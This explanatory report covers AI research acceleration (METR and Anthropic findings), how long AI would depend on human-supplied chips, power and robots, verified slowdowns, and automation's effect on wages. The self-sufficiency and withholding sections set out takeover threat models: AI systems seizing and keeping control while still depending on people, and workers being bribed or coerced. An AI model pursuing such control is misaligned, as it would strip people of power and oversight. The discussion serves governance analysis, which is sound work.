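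Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment.

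Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also said in October 2026 that the company's AI development was speeding up and that its models had begun helping to build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, is more restrained. It says that AI agents work as assistants, writing most of the company's production code and fixing bugs, and that people still have to review code changes before they go in.

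In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Such remarks are weaker evidence than METR's measurements, and executives have an interest in making their company's progress sound exciting.

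METR's figure of 1.9 may still be too high, especially if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Better tests would help to settle this, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research requires are becoming harder to measure.

Even a clear doubling of the pace of research would not show that r is above 1, because a better tool can double the speed once without causing any further speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages, all of them necessary: better models add research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than before, the second only slightly stronger, and the third a bit stronger, and concludes that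 the whole loop "could still go either way".

### Scarce compute and slow experiments

The middle stage is doubtful because researchers test most ideas by training or running models, which takes chips. A company that replaced its researchers with AI would gain a huge workforce but no more chips for experiments. It might even have fewer, since the AI researchers would need chips to run on.

Suppose that research effort in the growth model is an even blend of labour and compute, so that doubling both doubles effort, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.4 (the square root of 2). Extra AI labour then counts for half as much, which halves r. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1. The one-off jump shrinks too. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress 63-fold if only labour mattered, but about 8-fold under the even blend.

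Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Algorithmic improvements have done this throughout the history of AI, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the AI workforce grew, r would return to its original value. The dispute is then about how many useful experiments can be run with less compute. Davidson points out that some algorithms may prove useful only at a larger scale than anyone has tried. A company with a fixed supply of chips could not find those by running many small experiments.

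METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while the growth of training compute did not speed up. That is hard to reconcile with the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster. But as Davidson says, it does not test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

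Training time is a separate constraint, because training a new generation of models can take months. If a year's progress is to fit into five weeks, companies cannot wait three months to find out whether each new design works. Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to also shorten training runs. Developers can also improve a system without retraining it from scratch, for example by giving it better tools or surrounding software. Both would help, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish a training run sooner cannot also use that gain to train a more capable model.

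### Research judgement

Another objection is that AI has so far taken over the easier parts of research. Humans still mostly decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic accepts this and describes it as the gap between today's systems and one that could design its own successor.

To see whether the gap is closing, Anthropic reviewed real research sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the step the researcher took. The suggestion from the best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and that from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

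Anthropic had picked moments where the person's choice could have been better, so the models were not being compared with people at their best. On a separate set of 127 moments where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which shows that it did not simply favour AI. But it had information about which sessions had gone well or badly, and this could have biased its verdicts towards the models in the first set and towards the people in the second. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either number alone. It supports the fairly modest conclusion that models are getting better at correcting research that has gone off course, but it doesn't show that they would choose a good research programme.

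Anthropic has two replies to the objection. First, judgement may matter less than people think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. Second, AI may eventually acquire judgement, as it acquired the ability to explain jokes.

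If AI never learned to direct research, Anthropic expects that progress would still compound, because each researcher could direct far more work than before. Research would be faster, but only a few thousand people would be directing it, and their number would not grow as the software improved. Progress at such a company could speed up a great deal and then level off. The full argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI taking over the directing too.

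### Amdahl's law

The general form of this point is *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If machines do 90% of the work a hundred times faster, for instance, the whole job gets only about 9 times faster. Even if the machines took no time at all, the job would get only 10 times faster, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before.

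Applying the law to Anthropic's estimate for August gives a rough check on METR's result. If AI did 26% of the research in no time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. A figure of 1.9 would therefore mean that AI is also speeding up the work people still lead, which is probably true, or that something other than AI is contributing.

Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind. As Claude wrote more code, review became the new bottleneck because people could not keep up. Staff also had far more ideas for projects than they could pursue. To speed up review, Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change. When the company tried the tool on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website. That is useful, but the company could not yet have dropped human review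 without accepting more failures.

The usual reply is that the share of work left to people shrinks as models improve. Amdahl's law gives the limit for a given p, but p rises. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This reply is correct but incomplete, because the last few tasks are very important. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit from 10 times to 100 times, so the final tenth of the work matters more than all the rest. A laboratory where AI was brilliant at nearly everything, but a person had to approve each major experiment, might be closer to today's pace than to an explosion. People could choose to keep such a step for safety, though a company racing a rival would be under pressure to remove it.

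The law also limits how much a very fast laboratory could change the outside world. Anthropic's example is that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. AI could exceed human ability at research, mathematics and programming within a few years and still have to wait for clinical trials, building permits and new power stations. It would also still run on chips from factories that people operate.

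## How long machines would still need people

Every AI system today depends on electricity, chips and buildings that people supply and maintain. By Emerson's reasoning, this dependence gives people some power over whoever controls the machines. How much that power matters depends on how long the dependence lasts and whether people could use the power.

### What self-sufficiency requires

Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI that no longer needs people. In Planned Obsolescence she defines it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Meeting this definition depends on what companies have built as well as what the AI can do. An AI that knew how to run power stations through robots would not qualify if people still ran the stations, because the electricity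 might stop before it could build the robots.

Electricity is the most urgent requirement. Just to keep the existing systems running, robots would have to operate and repair the power stations and power lines, and maintain the data centres, the large buildings that house and cool the chips.

The AI systems could at first run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would need new chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, and factories would have to turn it into silicon and cut that into thin discs called wafers. Chip factories would then etch circuits into the wafers, using lithography machines to print the patterns with light. According to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that can print the most powerful AI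 chips. The AI systems would therefore have to take over the work of ASML and its suppliers. They would then need new data centres and power stations for the chips.

The robots doing all this would wear out, so the systems would also need factories for motors, gears, sensors and batteries. In the longer run, the systems would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect their equipment from geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids.

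### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expects automated AI research to come first. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI will be barely able to do this research by itself within a couple of years, will matter more to it than people do a couple of years later, and will do it better without people within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, run mines and make chips. Automating the production of AI would then mostly require installing these systems in enough places and building enough robots.

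Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree much less about software than a reader would expect from these numbers. Lee would not be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he doubts that the physical side can keep up.

Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars also work now, and Lee expects it to take years more to build enough of them and get permission to run them. He does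 not think anyone is close to building a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a human body. Once the first one exists, he would allow another ten to twenty years for the world to have 100 million to a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

### Bodies, control software and repair

Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese news report. For the whole of 2025, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate about 16,000. The counts differ widely, though all of them show very fast growth. Counterpoint found just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, while the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than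 40,000 for China alone, as reported by 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

Few of these robots do useful work. More than 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). By Counterpoint's count, factories and warehouses worldwide received about 4,000 robots in those six months. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, earned only $174,362 in the same half-year and had three robots at its main customer. The founder of LinkerBot, another robotics company, estimated that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were really working.

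Cotra thinks the main obstacle is control software, as she believes it was for self-driving cars, and the researcher Carl Shulman agrees. If they are right, the change could come quickly, because a company can copy better software to every robot it has already sold. Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and human hands are full of touch sensors that robots lack. The interviewer, Clara Collier, adds the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not have the sensors to record the touch data a robot would need to learn from.

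Some evidence supports Cotra's view. Denain and Rivière point out that software has often made up for weak hardware in robotics, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance by adding bigger knobs.

Reliability is harder to work around. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Durability would matter even if cost did not. If replacing a robot took ten weeks of robot labour, including mining and making the parts, robots that lasted twelve weeks would spend five sixths of their time on replacement. If they lasted less than ten weeks, their population would shrink. If they lasted ten years, replacement would take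 only about 2% of their time. Lee's point about repair therefore applies to self-sufficiency as well as to cost, and better control software would solve the problem only if it also made the robots more durable or easier to replace.

### How fast robots could multiply

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could grow once someone builds a robot that can do most manual jobs, with people still running the factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world's current output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million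 a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

If production doubled every year after that, starting from the higher range, the total would pass 100 million around 2034. So Cotra's date is physically possible even with Lee's lower figure for the number of robots, but only if demand surges by about 2029, and the robots that would cause that surge do not exist yet. Fewer robots would be enough if Cotra is right that a machine population could manage with millions.

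These estimates leave out robots that build robots, which is where Shulman's argument starts. At present, adding factories without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If robots did all the work, an economy could add workers along with factories, and its growth would depend on how long the robots and factories took to build copies of themselves. The world economy now takes about fifteen years to double. Shulman thinks a robot economy could double in well under a year, and eventually perhaps in a month or two.

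He bases this on how quickly machines could recoup the money or energy spent on them. An AI chip cost about $30,000 when he spoke, so a chip that did the work of someone paid $100 an hour would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous use. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and could replace several factory workers if its software were good enough. The best solar panels generate the energy used to make them in less than a year. He also points to living things as proof that complex systems can copy themselves quickly. Duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and cyanobacteria in as little as twelve hours.

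The argument is weak where it infers doubling time from payback time. A wage of $100 an hour would not last long if companies could make millions of workers at will. Fast growth also means paying for the factories up front. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion worth of plant and equipment. Shulman accepts that this would raise costs, but expects better technology and the high value of the work to outweigh it. Growth is still limited by the slowest necessary step, and a chip factory that takes at least six months to build rules out doubling every month with today's methods. Duckweed avoids this limit because it doesn't need a factory. A doubling time of one year is much more plausible, and would still take a robot workforce from 10 million to a billion in less than seven years.

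### Knowledge and profit in chip factories

Lee imagines a semiconductor industry without its workers. Whether AI would acquire those workers' practical knowledge depends partly on whether anyone would profit from teaching it.

Lee doubts that companies would profit much from automating a fab. They would save a few thousand salaries, but the fab might not produce chips any faster. He assumes that machines already do most of the routine work there, and that people remain because someone has to know what to do when a machine breaks. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and Collier notes that a shortage of trained people keeps hindering efforts to expand chip production in the United States. Lee agrees that more fabs would be very profitable, but suspects that the hard part is moving the Taiwanese experts'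 knowledge to new places. If so, this somewhat strengthens Cotra's case, because companies would pay more to get that knowledge into a machine if it were scarcer.

The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain, where a mine or a valve maker may gain little from training an AI on its particular work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned to write essays, converse and program at about the same time. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

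### Thousands of people or tens of millions

The two also disagree about a weaker milestone, in which machines still need some people, but only for physical work. Lee can imagine an AI that runs a whole society and makes all the high-level decisions, while people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

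Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs that robots cannot finish need someone on site and are scattered across the world, in mines and forests, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces under buildings. Cotra's guess for today is also tens of millions, and she would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. She adds that machines might avoid this route if a superintelligence invented tiny self-copying devices based on biology. Lee accepts that this could happen eventually, but thinks it could take decades.

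### Withholding chips, power and labour

Until machines can replace what people provide, people could in principle refuse to provide it. Chips look easiest to withhold because so few companies can make them, and the governments that host ASML and TSMC could stop most of the supply. But the chips already in data centres would keep working, and more efficient software would let them run more copies of the AI systems. Cutting off the electricity would take effect at once, but data centres are spread over many countries, and each government would lose by switching off its own while others kept theirs running. If Shulman is right about growth, a country that did so could soon face rivals with economies ten or a hundred times the size of its own.

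Workers would find it even harder to organise. AI now depends on tens of millions of them, most doing ordinary jobs for ordinary wages, and a miner has little reason to know or care which metal ends up in a data centre. If automation cut their number to a few thousand, they could organise more easily, but a company or an AI system could also bribe or coerce them more easily. Cotra sees this as a reason to watch the number closely.

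People would also have to act at the right time. Early on, most would see no reason to give up something useful, and later, giving it up might not work. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are. The only conclusive test would be to withdraw those workers, and nobody would do that as an experiment.

Even if people switched the machines off with perfect coordination and timing, they would lose what the machines do for them. As machines take over more work, that loss grows, and withdrawing human labor would disrupt the machines less. People's bargaining position can therefore get much worse years before anyone builds self-sufficient AI.

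### Verified slowdowns as a test case

A coordinated slowdown of AI development would be the mildest version of withholding, because people would keep the machines they have and hold back only the compute for building better ones. In a poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that development needs to slow down, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

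Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It says one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less", since it would mostly change which company leads. A meaningful pause would need several leading companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each company would also have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Checking this is harder than counting missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips involved have many other uses, and whoever cheats could take the lead.

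The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa puts the chance of a slowdown at zero and doubts that Anthropic is serious about one, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic does have an interest in looking responsible while it stays near the front. But more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues also argue that the United States could usefully start alone, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods, and so would slow down too. This weakens the case against one country slowing down first, but not the case against one company doing so while its domestic rivals carry on.

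The most important thing to verify is how the chips are being used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Auditors would also have to know about every chip, because a company could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored ones.

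Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would use such reports to enforce a limit on the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They say this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more lasting. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that basic auditing would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger measures could keep the error to about 6%. Even then, a company that hid another 6% of its compute would have 40% more for the restricted research than the 15% cap allows.

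The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Everyone who uses the data centres would then lose their services, and that loss is what makes withholding hard to bear. Better verification would let countries stop the research and keep the services running. People's power over the machines therefore depends partly on auditing technology. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is still working on it.

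### Influence before self-sufficiency

Kings depended on peasants for food but still ruled them, because peasants rarely managed to refuse together and suffered badly when they tried. Machines, or the people who own them, could be in a similar position for a long time. They would need millions of people to keep supplying chips and electricity, but nobody would have to force those people to work, because each could be replaced, would want the wages, and would probably rely on the machines for other things.

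Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, since otherwise they would destroy themselves too. Controlling people requires much less than that, so she argues that developers should have safeguards in place well before self-sufficient AI exists.

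## Whether human work would keep its value

Machines may need millions of people for a long time, but what those people would earn is uncertain. Most people get nearly everything they need by selling their work. A machine that can do the same work gives employers an alternative, so by Emerson's reasoning workers lose power, and they may lose income too.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) distinguish two futures. In one, workers have to move from old kinds of expertise to new ones, which is hard but familiar. In the other, machines are so capable and cheap that human expertise loses its economic value. Economists who have modelled the second future disagree about whether wages would fall, but they mostly agree that people's share of total income would fall.

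### Substitutes, complements and comparative advantage

A machine is a *substitute* for a worker if an employer can use it in the worker's place. It is a *complement* if it makes the worker's own work more valuable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans can make the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects AI to be a substitute for Uber drivers, because it can take over all of their tasks.

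People who doubt that machines could make human work worthless often appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or clean 4 rooms, while a person can write 1 report or clean 2 rooms. Cleaning a room takes the machine as long as writing 5 reports, but takes the person only as long as writing half a report. If the person cleans rooms for the machine's owner in exchange for 2 reports each, both do better than they would alone.

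The principle guarantees that such a trade exists, but the person may not earn enough from it to live on. The owner will never pay more for a clean room than the cost of the 15 minutes the machine would take to clean it. The person cleans two rooms an hour, so they can earn at most the cost of half an hour of machine time. If the machine costs $1 an hour to run, that is 50 cents an hour, whatever food costs. Barnett (2025) argues more generally, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough calories. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones.

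### A worked example

A standard formula for an economy's output shows what happens to wages when machines replace people perfectly:

output = K^0.4 × (L + M)^0.6

L is the number of people working, M is the number of machine workers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, tools and roads. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Here that is 0.6 × (K / (L + M))^0.4, so the wage depends on the amount of other capital per worker, human or machine.

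Suppose output starts at 100 with no machine workers, and companies then add nine machine workers for every person:

| | Output | People's wages | Income from machine workers | Income from other capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Nine per person, K unchanged | 398 | 24 | 215 | 159 | 6% |
| Nine per person, K ten times larger | 1,000 | 60 | 540 | 400 | 6% |

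In the second row, ten workers share the tools that one worker had before. Output nearly quadruples, but the wage falls to about 40% of its old level. In the third row, other capital has grown to match, and the wage is back at its old level. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares this to the arrival of immigrants with the same skills as the local population, after which wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough capital for everyone.

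People's share of income does not recover, because it depends only on the proportion of workers who are people. The share also roughly measures how much output would fall if people stopped working. Output would fall to nothing in the first row, but by only about 6% in the third. People could therefore earn as much as ever and still have lost most of their bargaining power.

How long the economy would stay in the second row depends on how quickly factories and roads can be expanded to keep up with the machines. Barnett notes that the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. But AI would probably also improve technology, and in the example, a 2.5-fold rise in productivity would offset the entire fall in wages.

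Wages can also fall while capital is growing. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector that uses only robots and another in which people work with equipment. As robots become more productive, owners move their money from equipment to robots, leaving people with worse tools. If equipment has the same exponent as K above, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows at least two thirds as fast as robots' productivity. If robots improved by 30% a year, workers would have to improve by 20% a year, about ten times the rate that rich countries have managed since the Industrial Revolution.

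### Land, energy and the price of food

Unlike factories, land does not grow with investment. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of income today. Suppose land gets 5%, and the other two exponents shrink to 0.38 and 0.57 to make room. If the total workforce and other capital both grow a millionfold, with no other change in technology, the wage falls only by half, but the rent on land rises about 500,000-fold, so an hour's pay rents a millionth as much land as before.

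Barnett expects that in the long run, demand from a huge population of machines will raise the price of land until a person's wages can't buy enough to eat. Expensive land would matter little for goods that need almost none, but food needs a lot. Without such machines, starvation would reduce the number of workers and push wages back up to subsistence. If machines can do all the work, wages can instead fall to the cost of powering a machine, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

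Better technology can hold this off by getting more from the same land, as it did throughout the industrial era, but Barnett argues that it cannot do so forever. Even at 1% a year, productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument about physical limits supports a fall at some point but gives little indication of when, since Barnett thinks the limits are still far away. The 20-year figure must therefore depend mainly on machine workers multiplying faster than the factories and roads they use, and the factories and roads might catch up.

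### When part of the work still needs people

The results are very different if machines cannot do everything. Suppose half of all tasks still need a person, and that both halves are essential. A simple formula for this is:

output = 2KL / (K + L)

K now stands for all machines and other capital, which do half of the tasks, and L for people, who do the other half. If K and L start out equal, people get 50% of income. If K then grows tenfold, output rises only 1.8-fold, but the wage rises 3.3-fold and people's share of income rises to 91%. Their half of the work has become the bottleneck, so an extra worker adds a great deal to output while an extra machine adds almost nothing. The bottleneck that protects wages also prevents explosive growth, because even with unlimited machines output would only double, while the wage would reach four times its starting level.

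Charles Jones calls the slowest essential tasks *weak links*. He observes that computers can invert matrices (a routine step in many calculations) very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and Jones calculates that infinite software would make Americans only about 2% richer, much as Amdahl's law would suggest.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a simulation of the US economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are gone. These dates are rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each year, a step they call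 "heroic".

Automating more tasks can raise wages, because people move to the tasks that are left and get more of each one done. But rising wages also make it more profitable to automate the remaining tasks. Trammell and Korinek argue that if it is possible at any cost to build machines that do all work, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if the machines do not improve. They summarise a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which automation is eventually complete, and wages rise at first, then fall and stay low.

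New kinds of work could keep human labor valuable for longer, as they have before. Few people a century ago could have imagined the job of web developer. But new tasks draw on the same human abilities, so a machine with all those abilities could do them too.

### What people would earn if machines could do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines can eventually do every kind of work with enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He divides work into *bottleneck work*, such as producing energy and food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary work*, which does not. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and, possibly, academic economics.

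Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, the economy would have a fixed amount of it and ever more of everything else, so assigning machines to it would become worthwhile. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only where wages are too low to justify using compute instead. A person's wage therefore cannot exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace that person.

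Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AGI level if the whole economy is efficient. If a representative group of workers moved to a region without AI and worked as they had before AGI, they would produce output worth their old wages. In an efficient economy, they must already be producing at least that much where they are. Some workers could still lose a great deal while others gain. The argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. In the worked example, total wages fall because the workers in the AI-free region would also need their old share of factories and tools. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. Barnett's long-run forecast depends on that expansion eventually stopping.

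Even with the floor, people's share of income falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as the human brain. The stock of chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, there would be one virtual worker for each of the world's 8 billion people in about eight years. If each one's work were worth as much as a person's, people's share under Restrepo's formula would then be half, and about 6% a little more than three years later. Physical work would take longer to automate, since it needs robots as well as chips.

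The four positions differ mainly in what they assume will stay scarce:

| | What machines can do | What stays scarce | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | All work | Factories and roads at first, land and energy later | May rise for years, but probably end up below subsistence |
| Trammell and Korinek | All or nearly all work | Depends on the scenario | Rise, stagnate or fall |
| Restrepo | All work, given enough compute | Compute | Total stays at or above its old level, with a ceiling |
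| Jones | More and more tasks, the last of them after decades | Work that machines cannot yet do | Rise in jobs that keep some essential tasks, fall in jobs that keep none |

Jones is therefore describing a period that could come before the other three, and he does not deny that full automation would change the outcome. The dispute is mostly about how long the last tasks will remain unautomated. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

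Customers may also prefer that a person do some kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek give childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as examples. They compare people to horses, which do a much smaller share of the world's work than they once did, although total spending on them has not approached zero. Restrepo is more sceptical. He imagines an AI that has the skills of the world's best therapists, is available at any hour and never tires, and he doubts that many patients would insist on a human. A preference for people could give some of them good incomes, but economic theory does not predict how many people would benefit or how much they would earn.

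### What happened to jobs by late 2026

AI cannot yet replace people in every job. The best agent fails on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Labour statistics therefore cannot show what would happen after full automation, but they can show whether AI is already replacing people in some jobs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence. It uses payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the top two fifths of occupations on this ranking and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the top group is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as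 in the other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mainly assists the worker, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Among customer service representatives, employment has fallen for young workers but held steady or grown for older ones, according to a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. The brief also cites studies that found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United Kingdom.

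This looks a lot like machines replacing beginners and complementing experienced workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks after adjusting for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the AI explanation for an earlier version of the findings is flawed.

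Higher interest rates are one rival explanation, since they discourage hiring. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers account for how sensitive each occupation is to rates or leave out technology companies. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, though nobody knows how much. It has not caused a general loss of jobs. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% over the period, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

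Evidence on pay is contradictory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that companies adjusted the number of workers rather than their base pay. In contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment company Apollo, finds that in occupations with heavy AI use, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The study compares whole occupations, so it could easily miss a fall in jobs that affects only the youngest workers. The wage result is strongest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners, so it may partly reflect the end of the unusually fast pay rises that low-paid workers received after the pandemic.

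In a broader count, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that white-collar employment, at about 31.9 million, is 1.5 million jobs below where it would be if its 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the ADP data, most of the missing workers were never hired. The shortfall alone doesn't establish the cause, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

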